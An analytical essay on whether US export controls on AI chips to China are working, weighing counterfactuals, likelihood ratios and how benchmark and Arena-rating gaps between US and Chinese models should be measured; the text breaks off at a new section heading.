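# What a narrowing US–China benchmark gap says about whether AI chip export controls work

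## The chip controls, the narrowing gap and the two readings of it

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them. Over the same period, Chinese AI models have come much closer to American ones on the standard tests. Some observers conclude that the controls are failing. Others answer that a follower can match a leader's results a little later and for less money, and that Chinese companies would be further along if they could buy the chips freely. Both sides accept the test scores but disagree about what the scores would have been without the controls.

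### Benchmarks, compute and the frontier

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers, such as several hundred mathematics problems or a collection of bugs in real software that a model has to fix. Every model gets the same tasks, so scores are comparable across developers and over time. Some organisations combine several benchmarks into one index and rank models by it. The frontier means the most capable models at a given date. Convergence means that the measured gap between the best American model and the best Chinese model shrinks over time. People often express that gap as a lag, the number of months between the leader's model reaching a level and the follower's model reaching it.

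Compute is the amount of computation available to train, run and experiment with models. A large language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, the developer's computers feed the model a piece of text, compare its guess at the next word with the real one, and adjust the parameters slightly, repeating this over trillions of words. Nearly all of that work is multiplication of large tables of numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that this work suits graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once. It also cites estimates that the computing demand of large models doubles every six to ten months.

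A rough calculation shows that worse chips make a training run slower and more expensive, but not impossible. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations in a training run at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and reaches perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 10,000 of them would finish in about 17 days. The same number of chips a sixth as fast would take about three and a half months. To finish in 17 days, the developer would need 60,000 of the slower chips and the electricity to run them.

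Finished models use compute too, because the chips work through the parameters again for every word the model writes for every user. Developers also usually try many small training runs before committing to a large one.

### What the controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules, with the stated aim of protecting national security. They cover finished chips, and also the equipment, software and memory that Chinese factories would need to make comparable chips themselves. The main dates are these:

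- 7 October 2022: the Bureau required licences for advanced AI chips, for goods going to Chinese supercomputers, and for equipment to make advanced chips, as it announced in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The chip rules took effect two weeks later and caught Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China in which it slowed the link that carries data between chips, according to Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).
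- 17 October 2023: the Bureau stopped using the speed of that link as a test. Under Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), a chip needs a licence if it exceeds either a limit on total performance or a new limit on performance density, which is performance relative to the chip's size. The Bureau also extended the licence requirement to the foreign branches of companies with headquarters in China. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has fewer computing cores but fast memory, so that it suits running models better than training them.
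- 2 December 2024: the Bureau added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, along with 24 types of chipmaking equipment. It put 140 more entities on its list of restricted buyers, as Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) records.
- 9 April 2025: the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence as well. Nvidia (2025) took a charge of $4.5 billion on unsold stock and purchase commitments. In August the Bureau approved H20 sales after all, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.
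- 13 January 2026: the Bureau announced case-by-case review of licences for the H200, a much stronger chip, in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Until then it had presumed refusal. President Trump had promised the change on 8 December 2025, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government.
- 17 November 2026: Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping the H200 and its relatives to China, after $2.4 billion of licensed sales in one quarter, as reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. A day earlier the Trump administration had moved to limit Chinese companies' remote use of chips in data centres abroad.

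The January 2026 change was large on paper. The H20 had been the best chip that Chinese firms could legally buy, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes it as about six times less powerful than the H200. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate a similar effect, with the change cutting the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips by a factor of 6.7, from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

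Very little of this reached Chinese data centres at first. In late February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By July more buyers held licences, but Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, still called deliveries negligible. This was partly because Beijing restricted H200 imports to push Chinese companies towards domestic chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report of around 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. If a Chinese developer was short of H200s in the summer of 2026, its own government was at least partly responsible, so it is hard to credit or blame Washington for whatever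 that developer released.

Export controls also work with a delay, because companies can keep using chips they already own. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) note in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that the Chinese company DeepSeek relied on H800s for R1, the model that shook stock markets in January 2025, and for its predecessor V3. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rule. R1 is therefore decent evidence of what a capable team could do with chips that rule allowed, but almost no evidence about the effect of the December 2024 rule.

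### The convergence as people described it in 2026

By the middle of 2026 most accounts agreed that the gap had narrowed a lot. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalled that some experts had put the American lead at three years or more in 2022. It then shrank to months, he wrote, and in July 2026, after new models from Moonshot AI and Alibaba, "seemingly" to weeks. (Chow's paper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, as his article discloses.)

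An Associated Press story of 15 September, published by ABC News as *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), described China as rapidly catching up although US-led restrictions had blocked its access to some of the most advanced chips and the machines to make them. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the AP that the gap was "narrow and fragile". The story's main example was Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. In July it ranked third in the world on the index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. By mid-September it ranked ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI.

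A rank only counts the models ahead, so the fall from third to ninth place doesn't give the lag in months. A few American releases in quick succession can push a model down six places while its own score stays the same. Estimates of the lag also vary. Chow's starting point of three years or more is at least two and a half times the 12 to 14 months used in another account of the same narrowing. The narrowing itself seems well supported, but its size depends heavily on who is measuring and how.

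### Who holds each reading

The other account is *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a spring 2026 essay by Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis who has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies. He argues against the belief that the United States can preserve a lead in models by denying China compute. He writes that the gap was once estimated at 12 to 14 months and has narrowed to roughly two or three, while Washington "steadily ramped up export controls on even mid-tier data center GPUs". He adds that the controls have sped up China's move to its own chips and prompted efficiency gains like DeepSeek's. This is the failure reading, which holds that the narrowing gap shows the controls make little difference to what Chinese developers can build.

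Graylin holds this view with reservations. He grants that the controls on chipmaking equipment had a near-term effect on Huawei and on SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and he still puts their domestic alternatives one to two generations behind. He also thinks some controls might buy time if a war came. "Steadily" oversimplifies a little, since Washington relaxed its rules in August 2025 and again in January 2026, though he can fairly reply that no H200 had been sold when he wrote.

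A harder problem for him is his passing remark that Beijing is slowing its own AI laboratories by restricting their purchases of Nvidia chips. If a shortage of Nvidia chips slows those laboratories when Beijing causes it, a shortage caused by Washington should slow them too. The lag could still shrink if other things sped the laboratories up by more than the shortage slowed them.

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from nearly the same facts. His April 2025 commentary, which RAND republished as *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), opens with a forecast that China would likely match American model capabilities that year. He still defended the controls because, in his view, they impose burdens that have substantially slowed China, and they limit the total compute of its economy more than any single training run. His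 position fits the follower reading, in which Chinese developers match American ones on tasks that now take little compute and trail on tasks that take a lot, partly because of the controls.

Heim also argues that the government ran the controls badly. An error in the 2022 rule allowed the A800 and H800, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that go into finished chips) for Huawei through a Chinese front company. Heim estimates that these dies gave China the computing power of about a million H100s. If he is right, Chinese developers never faced the controls as written, and their success is weaker evidence of what strict controls would do. But this defence risks becoming impossible to disprove if its supporters can attribute every good Chinese model to a leak.

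By Graylin's figure, American models still led by two or three months in the spring of 2026, so Heim's forecast was slightly early. More importantly, Heim defended the controls, predicted in advance that the models would converge under them, and explained why. It is therefore hard to treat the convergence as refuting him. It doesn't vindicate him either, because his claim that the controls slowed China depends on a comparison with a world in which Chinese companies could buy whatever chips they wanted, and nobody has observed that world.

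Other evidence also fits both readings. Jin and colleagues find that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted, relative to American research, towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently. This could mean that the controls are failing, because the shortage taught Chinese laboratories to do without the chips, or that they are working, because laboratories wouldn't reorganise their research around a shortage that didn't affect them.

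### The likelihood ratio

When two sides cite the same result as evidence, the likelihood ratio measures how strongly the result favors one claim over the other. It is the probability of the result if one claim is true, divided by its probability if the rival claim is true.

Suppose a colleague's desk is empty on a Monday, and you wonder whether she is on holiday or at home with flu. The empty desk is good evidence that she is not at work, but it doesn't help you choose between the two explanations. Its probability is close to 1 under both, so the ratio of those probabilities is about 1. Then you email her and get an out-of-office reply. People nearly always set one before a holiday (say 90% of the time) and less often when they wake up ill (say 30%), so the ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 in favour of the holiday.

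How far that should move you depends on where you started. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a claim A after a result E as P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E), where P(E | A) means the probability of E if A is true. Write the same line for the rival claim B and divide one by the other. P(E) cancels, and what remains is the odds form of the rule:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If it is February and you thought flu twice as likely as a holiday, your old odds on the holiday were 1 to 2. Multiplying by a likelihood ratio of 3 makes them 3 to 2, which raises the probability of a holiday from one third to 60%. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged however much of it you collect, even if you check the empty desk every hour.

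For the chip controls, the result is convergence, and the two claims are the failure reading and the follower reading. Estimating the ratio takes several steps, in order. The first is for each side to state its counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the controls, because its reading doesn't predict anything in particular until then. The second is to choose a measure of the gap, since ranks, scores and lags can move in different directions, and to separate tasks that now take little compute from those that still take a lot. The third is to write down the further assumptions each reading needs to predict a benchmark result. One can then estimate the probability of convergence under each reading and divide. If the ratio is close to 1, it is more useful to look for observations that the two readings predict differently. The last step is to try the procedure on a single reported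 result.

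## State what each reading says would have happened without the controls

Saying the controls are failing means claiming that Chinese developers would be roughly where they are now if Washington had never restricted chip exports. A benchmark gap only measures how far apart two groups of models are on a given date. Inferring the controls' effect from it requires an assumption about what the gap would have been without them, and people who argue about the controls rarely state theirs.

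### A level and an effect

With the gap measured in months of lag, the relation is

observed lag = lag without controls + effect of controls

where the effect is the number of months that the controls add. It is negative if they shorten the lag. The equation holds by definition, because the effect simply is the difference between the other two quantities, so it proves nothing by itself. It does make plain that benchmarks supply only one number out of three.

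Suppose the lag was 12 months on the day the controls began, before they could have had any effect, and is 6 months now. At least three histories fit:

| What the controls did | Lag now without controls | Effect of controls | Observed lag now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 months | 0 | 6 months |
| Slowed Chinese developers | 2 months | +4 months | 6 months |
| Backfired | 9 months | −3 months | 6 months |

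If the controls slowed Chinese developers by four months, the effect grew from nothing to four months while the lag halved, so the lag can shrink even as the effect grows. Both the 2 in the table and the 6 above it are assumptions about what would have happened without the controls. The view that the controls did nothing assumes that Chinese developers would have closed exactly half the gap without them.

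If Chinese models wouldn't be ahead without the controls, the controls can't have set China back by more than the observed lag, so the maximum possible effect shrinks with the lag. Graylin put that lag at two or three months in the spring of 2026. If the controls had held China back by a full year, Chinese models would otherwise be leading by nine or ten months. This seems to me the strongest support that convergence gives the failure reading.

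Some supporters of the controls reject the assumption. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington policy institute, calls it "entirely possible" that China would already be ahead without the controls. It bases this on the period before the controls, when leading Chinese firms produced more AI patents than American ones, published nearly as many highly cited papers, and spent nearly as much on data centres. The report adds that the controls can also affect the lag by giving American companies more chips. Nvidia has had more orders than it could fill since 2022, so a chip it couldn't sell in China went to another buyer, usually an American company. A study of Chinese laboratories alone would miss that part of the effect.

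Supporters of the controls also infer their effect from the level of Chinese technology alone. According to CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*, when Huawei released phones with advanced Chinese-made chips in 2023, Beijing cited them as early evidence that China was out-innovating the controls, while American experts and officials cited them as evidence that the controls were working. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls Huawei's weakness against Nvidia evidence that the controls are working, but that weakness is also a level and doesn't by itself show what the controls changed. He makes a better case when he gives a mechanism, which is that Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't get past an older production process without equipment that the United States and its allies refuse to sell.

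### What the government said it wanted

Whether the controls have failed depends partly on what they were for. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave its reasons in the October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It intended to "limit the PRC's ability to obtain advanced computing chips or further develop AI" and supercomputers for purposes contrary to American security and foreign policy, namely military decision-making, the design of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and surveillance. The rule sets no target for the gap between US and Chinese models and no date for judging whether the controls have worked.

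Three weeks before the rule, Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, set out a more ambitious goal. The United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies, but now, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He was talking about foundational technologies, and his examples were advanced logic and memory chips, though people often quote the line as if it were about AI models. He also praised the controls on Russia for imposing costs on an adversary, a separate goal that a policy can meet without preventing anything.

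Later writers have filled in what the official texts left vague. McGuire describes the goal as maximising the American advantage in AI by making it hard for China to develop or run models at scale. Barath Harithas, in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, complains that nobody has well-defined measures of success, so analysts praise the controls one moment and condemn them the next. He proposes that the controls should raise the cost of competing until improvised solutions stop working. These are reasonable goals, but it would be unfair to judge the 2022 officials by them, or to excuse those officials because the target they missed was written later by someone else.

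### What people mean by "failing"

On the most literal reading, the controls have no effect on compute because Chinese companies get the chips anyway. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), which uses Tencent as its main example, presents evidence that major Chinese firms still obtained controlled chips. If the controls didn't reduce compute, they would have failed by both the Bureau's standard and Sullivan's. The literal reading is close to true for the first year. CSIS's DeepSeek report, citing The Information, notes that the A800 and H800 were so similar to the originals that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while Nvidia could still sell them.

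The claim that Chinese labs would have had about the same chips without the controls is much harder to believe for the period after October 2023, because labs that obtained some controlled chips may still have obtained fewer than they would have bought in an open market. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in July 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". However, AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) mentions media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be sitting unused, often in badly run data centres belonging to state-owned firms. A country can have idle chips in one place and a shortage in another, but the reports make a simple story of scarcity less convincing.

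Others accept that the controls reduced China's compute but deny that this affected its models. AI Frontiers finds that restrictions on equipment badly hurt Chinese chipmaking, but says the hardware limits did "not really" hold back the capability of Chinese models. *Whack-a-Chip* attributes this to better training software, which let Chinese laboratories build strong models on weaker chips. If this is right, the Bureau succeeded in restricting China's ability to obtain chips but failed to restrict its ability to develop AI.

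I don't think AI Frontiers has shown that the controls haven't seriously slowed Chinese models, though. For chipmaking, the article considers how far China would have got without the controls. For models, it relies on benchmarks on which the two countries are fairly evenly matched, which again infers the controls' effect from the current level of performance. Similar benchmark scores also don't rule out an effect on how much China can use AI. After the release of R1, DeepSeek restricted access to its service, presumably because it lacked the chips to run the model for everyone who wanted it. The Bureau cared about what China does with AI, so such a shortage counts towards its goal even if it never affects a test score.

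A milder complaint is that the controls had some effect, but less than the policy sought. The official texts are almost useless for judging this, because any effect satisfies "limit" and no lead satisfies "as large as possible". Officials' private expectations are more informative. Government sources told CSIS that they had thought the 2022 rule would leave Chinese customers with Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017. They hadn't realised that Nvidia could slow down finished A100s by blowing tiny fuses on the chip, turning them into A800s it could legally export. Former officials said that by December 2022 it was clear inside the government that the policy wouldn't have its intended impact, but the Bureau didn't change the rule until October 2023. By that standard, the controls fell well short in their first year. The sources are anonymous, and some may have blamed the execution to protect the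 idea of the controls, but their account fits the dates.

### Whether the controls backfire

The last meaning is that the controls speed up the Chinese industry they were supposed to slow, which makes the effect in the equation negative. Graylin counts China's faster move to its own chips against the controls, because it leaves the United States with less leverage later. Castro, in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, agrees that the controls increasingly undermine American goals. This would be the worst failure by Sullivan's standard, because he wanted a lead in chips.

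Angela Zhang, a law professor quoted by CSIS, argues that the restrictions "inadvertently spurred" Chinese innovation. CSIS replies that every leading AI company, American or Chinese, was already trying to get more out of each chip because there was a lot of money in it, and that DeepSeek's efficiency gains continued a trend that began before the controls. I find this reply mostly persuasive. The controls probably changed which efficiencies Chinese engineers worked on, since the H800's slow links between chips rewarded finding ways around them. That could still leave them further behind than engineers who had fast links and could spend their time on something else.

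The argument about chipmaking is harder to dismiss because the controls have two opposing effects there. Restricting Nvidia's sales gives Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia, while restricting equipment limits how many chips Huawei can make for them. Which effect is larger may depend on how long one waits. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* ties the answer to when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives in two or three years, the controls work in time. If it takes a decade or more, China may become self-sufficient first, making the controls counterproductive. The effect could therefore be positive in 2026 and negative in 2035, and no benchmark result from 2026 would reveal this.

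The backfire reading also depends on a counterfactual, that China would have gone on buying American chips without the controls. There are reasons to doubt this. Before 2020 the Communist Party had already ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to replace foreign technology within three years, and SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips by July 2021, more than a year before the October 2022 rule. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that keeping China dependent indefinitely was never realistic and that the controls gain time. On the other hand, Huawei's founder told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency across the chip industry by 2028. Rasser doesn't believe China will meet that date for the most advanced chips, but an effort on that scale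 is presumably partly a response to American pressure.

Other critics focus on harm to the United States. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) argues that lost sales in China leave American chipmakers with less money for research. Federal Reserve researchers found that the controls cut the market value of American companies by more than $150 billion, according to a summary in Lawfare. But CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* reports that companies affected by the October 2022 rule later increased their research spending and patent filings more than a comparison group did. CSIS suspects that the boom in AI chips explains this, so the controls may still have done harm, but not enough to outweigh the boom.

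### The denial claim

Convergence refutes, or nearly refutes, the denial claim, which is that the controls will keep Chinese developers from building any model near the frontier. This claim predicts how capable Chinese models will be under the controls, so it can be tested without guessing what would have happened without them. Kimi K3's third place in July 2026 counts heavily against it.

The official texts don't make this claim. Graylin attributes it to the current regime, which he says tries to prevent China from developing any frontier capability, a goal he calls unenforceable. He may well be right about what some people in Washington hoped. But showing that denial has failed doesn't show that the controls make little difference. They may still have limited China's progress, and the progress it made under them doesn't by itself show by how much.

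Benchmarks can't test whether the denial claim would have come true if the government had closed the loopholes, because nobody carried out that policy. A better version of the claim gives a date. Harithas, of CSIS, estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million. He thought these totals mattered less than whether China could gather enough chips for one laboratory. China could already match the largest American training clusters, of about 100,000 chips, and might keep up as those grew to several hundred thousand. He expects this approach to stop working when a single frontier model takes millions of chips, around 2030 if current trends continue. Harithas predicted convergence in 2026, so it can't count against him, but it would count against him if Chinese models were still close to the frontier once training runs had grown to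 millions of chips.

### The ordinary-follower claim

On the follower reading, Chinese developers match US developers on cheap tasks and trail on expensive ones, partly because of the controls. One can accept this pattern but reject the cause. The ordinary-follower claim is that Chinese developers trail on expensive tasks because they have less money or started later, and would do so without any controls.

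James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief that the follower pattern appears because pushing the frontier takes ever more computing power, while reaching any given level takes less over time. Neither trend depends on export controls. A company in Paris that could buy any chip but had a tenth of the budget of the largest American laboratory would match last year's best results cheaply and fall short on whatever needs this year's biggest computers. Its scores would show the follower pattern even though the controls had no effect on it.

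So defenders of the controls need evidence about the cause, and their best evidence is about spending. McGuire reports that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and that Goldman Sachs expects the ratio to reach nine by 2027. He says this is because Chinese companies can't buy enough chips to fill more data centres. If CSIS is right that spending was nearly equal before the controls, the ordinary-follower claim is somewhat weaker, because the low Chinese spending it relies on would itself be a result of the controls.

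But the comparison of before and after is weak because the controls weren't the only thing that changed. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, within weeks of the first controls, and American spending on AI took off in the years that followed. Chinese companies might have spent less for ordinary commercial reasons. Graylin notes that the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year in 2026 came within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price, and a company that charges a tenth as much has a weaker case for building giant data centres. Liang's remark that money was never the problem supports the defenders of the controls, but DeepSeek belongs to a wealthy hedge fund and isn't typical. I suspect that both the controls and commercial reasons contributed to the lag. The follower pattern doesn't show how much each contributed, which matters a great deal for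 the policy.

### Published estimates of the counterfactual

Several people have tried to describe what would have happened without the controls, but none has convincingly estimated how far behind Chinese models would be.

The most detailed account of what would have happened without controls is an AI Frontiers article about chip factories. SMIC would have received an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the tool that makes the most advanced chips, in 2019, but the Dutch government blocked the sale under American pressure. In the article's scenario without that block, SMIC buys more machines, Beijing adds money, Western rivals invest less, and SMIC ends up a close second to TSMC. This is plausible, but the article doesn't estimate how quickly SMIC would have learned to use the machines. The Dutch decision also came three years before the chip controls, so the scenario is weak evidence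 about their effects.

McGuire multiplies the number of chips by the performance of each one, and calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own chipmakers could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029. He is estimating the effect of loosening one rule, and most of the chips never arrived. On models, he says only that DeepSeek and others would close the gap "much more quickly".

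Jin and colleagues come nearest to a proper research design because they have a comparison group. They counted how often developers copied ("forked") software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub around four American policy events, three of them export controls. For projects related to language models, the weekly number of copies rose by 0.143 per project among developers they classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those they classed as American. The difference suggests that Chinese developers turned to open models when the controls tightened. But they classed developers by time of day, counting every copy made up to hour 17 as Chinese and every later one as American, so European and Indian developers were counted as one or the other. DeepSeek also released V3 in the same month as the December 2024 rule, which might explain some of the increase. The study also measures only copying, which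 is very different from training a frontier model.

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* has the estimate closest to what the equation requires. It tentatively puts the cost of compute for Chinese companies at about 60% higher than it would be without the sanctions. This is an effect relative to a counterfactual, but it is an effect on a price.

One can try to convert this compute disadvantage into months. CSIS quotes an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that better algorithms and designs triple AI performance for a given amount of compute each year. If so, a company whose budget buys 1.6 times less compute can wait until the same result takes 1.6 times less, which would take log 1.6 / log 3 = 0.43 years, or about five months. Subtracting five months from a lag of two or three months would put Chinese models ahead in a world without controls, which CSIS thinks is possible.

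The formula is too crude to support that conclusion. For McGuire's figure of seven times less spending, it predicts a lag of log 7 / log 3 = 1.8 years, or 21 months, which is at least seven times the lag Graylin reports. Spending on data centres isn't the same as compute for training, and followers can copy published methods. Whatever shortens the 21-month lag probably shortens the five-month one too.

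## Choose how to measure the gap

In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. A few months later Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence, put the gap at 3%, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Stanford's is a percentage of a rating based on users' votes and Bloomberg's is a percentage of a test score. Epoch AI measures the gap in months instead, and finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025.

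The gap shrinks in some of these units even when the distance between the models stays the same. We need to know what narrowed before asking how probable that narrowing was if the controls work and if they don't.

### Score points

The simplest measure is the difference between two models' scores on the same test. If the American model solves 60 out of 100 problems and the Chinese model solves 50, the gap is 10 points. This is easy to check and has a concrete meaning for those problems, but it is limited because scores can't go above 100.

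A common way to model this is to let the score depend on how far the model's ability exceeds the difficulty of the test:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and scores approach 100% as ability increases but never reach it. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (successes per failure) by e, about 2.7.

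Now suppose that a follower is always exactly one unit behind the leader, and that both improve at the same speed. If the leader gains one unit a year, the follower is 12 months behind at every moment. Their scores on one test go like this:

| Leader's ability minus difficulty | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| −1 | 26.9 | 11.9 | 15.0 |
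| 0.5 | 62.2 | 37.8 | 24.5 |
| 2 | 88.1 | 73.1 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 95.3 | 88.1 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 98.2 | 95.3 | 2.9 |

The gap falls from 24 points to 3 even though the follower is still just as far behind in time. Near the top, a model's failure rate is roughly e^−(ability − difficulty), so if the follower is one unit of ability behind, the gap is roughly (e − 1) × e^−x, where x is the leader's ability minus the difficulty. Each further unit of progress by both models divides the gap by about 2.7. People call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them.

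The upper half of the table shows that on a new and very hard test, both models fail almost everything at first, so the gap starts small and then widens. The same constant lag therefore looks like divergence on a new benchmark and convergence on an old one, and a writer can support either conclusion by choosing a newer or older test.

Real benchmarks differ in how steeply scores rise with model capability. Epoch AI fits a curve to each benchmark and notes that steep ones saturate quickly, while shallow ones separate models over a wider range. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains the trade-off for test designers. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test is very sensitive, but only to models near that level. If the difficulties vary a lot, the test covers a wider range but has few questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

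The logarithm of the odds converts scores back into ability: ln(98.2 / 1.8) is 4.0 and ln(95.3 / 4.7) is 3.0, which recovers the assumed one-unit gap. This conversion becomes unreliable near the ceiling. On a test of 200 questions with independent answers, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 5 points in mid-range and just under 2 points in the last row of the table. A one-unit lead is therefore about five standard errors in the middle of the curve and less than two at the top. Invalid questions add to the problem. Stanford HAI cites a review of nine widely used benchmarks that found between 2% and 42% of the questions invalid. When the remaining gap is 3 points and 6% of the questions are invalid, the ranking may depend on which model's answers happen to match errors in the answer key.

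Benchmarks also saturate quickly. Epoch AI estimates that they tend to last one to three years, and Stanford HAI reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs in real software, rose from about 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline during 2025.

Saturation doesn't necessarily explain every narrowing. Bloomberg's 3% gap comes from LiveBench, on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or about 3% of either score. Undoing the curve gives a difference in ability of about 0.16 units. Bloomberg Intelligence also reported that the gap had been 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. If those figures are also from LiveBench, a constant difference of 0.16 units could have produced the 9% gap only if the leader scored around 42, and the 15% gap only if both models scored near zero. Leading models presumably scored well above that,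 so the best Chinese model did gain ground on LiveBench. However, this is only one benchmark, and the latest figure depends on one DeepSeek model. Only three of the 15 models in the ranking were Chinese.

### Arena ratings

Stanford's 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where a user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena uses the votes to rate models, much as chess federations use game results to rate players. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the highest-rated Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

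The American model's 39-point lead is 2.6% of its own rating and 2.7% of the Chinese model's, so Stanford's figure is a percentage of the Chinese model's rating. Stanford HAI doesn't always divide by the lower rating, though. It reports the 49-point lead of closed models over open-weight ones (models whose parameters anyone can download) as 3.4% in the chapter text, which is a percentage of the lower rating, and as 3.3% in the summary, which is a percentage of the higher one.

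Either percentage is close to meaningless, because the scale has no natural zero. Chess-style ratings predict votes with this formula:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^−((rating of A − rating of B) / 400))

Arena's predicted votes depend only on the difference between two models' ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave the predictions unchanged, but the lead would then be 1.6% of the Chinese model's rating. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points instead, the lead would be 8.4%. Percentage differences in temperature have the same problem. 20 °C is 100% more than 10 °C, but the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit, 68 and 50, differ by 36%.

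A 39-point lead is a small but real advantage. Under the formula, users should prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons, since 1 / (1 + 10^−0.0975) = 0.556.

In May 2023 the top American model, GPT-4, had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000, according to Fortune (2026). A 300-point lead means winning about 85% of comparisons. By February 2025 DeepSeek's R1 trailed by 5 points, which gives the leader a 50.7% chance of winning each comparison. A year later the lead was 39 points, nearly eight times as large. Stanford HAI's summary describes the gap as having "effectively closed", which is fair compared with 2023. But in its own data the gap had stopped narrowing by early 2025, and it has since fluctuated and, on balance, grown.

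The Next Web (2026) mixed units when it wrote that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%" from an earlier 17.5–31.6 percentage points across major benchmarks. The earlier range is in test scores and the later figure is a fraction of a rating, so you can't subtract one from the other. Stanford's data support a fall from more than 300 Arena points to 39.

Arena has no maximum score, so it can't saturate the way a fixed test does, but its users can become unable to tell models apart on easy requests. If two models both write a good birthday toast, the vote is nearly random even if one of them is far better at mathematics, so a gap on hard problems may barely affect the ratings. In March 2026 OpenAI's best model trailed Anthropic's by 22 points, and ByteDance's trailed OpenAI's by only 17. The three companies may really have been that close, or ordinary requests may no longer have separated their models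 well.

Developers can adapt to Arena too. Singh and colleagues, as summarised by Stanford HAI, argue that companies can privately test several variants of a model, which introduces a selection effect. They also found that training on extra data from Arena-style conversations improves results on tests derived from Arena. If Chinese and American developers adapt to Arena to different degrees, the rating gap changes for reasons that have little to do with compute.

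### Scales that estimate ability and difficulty together

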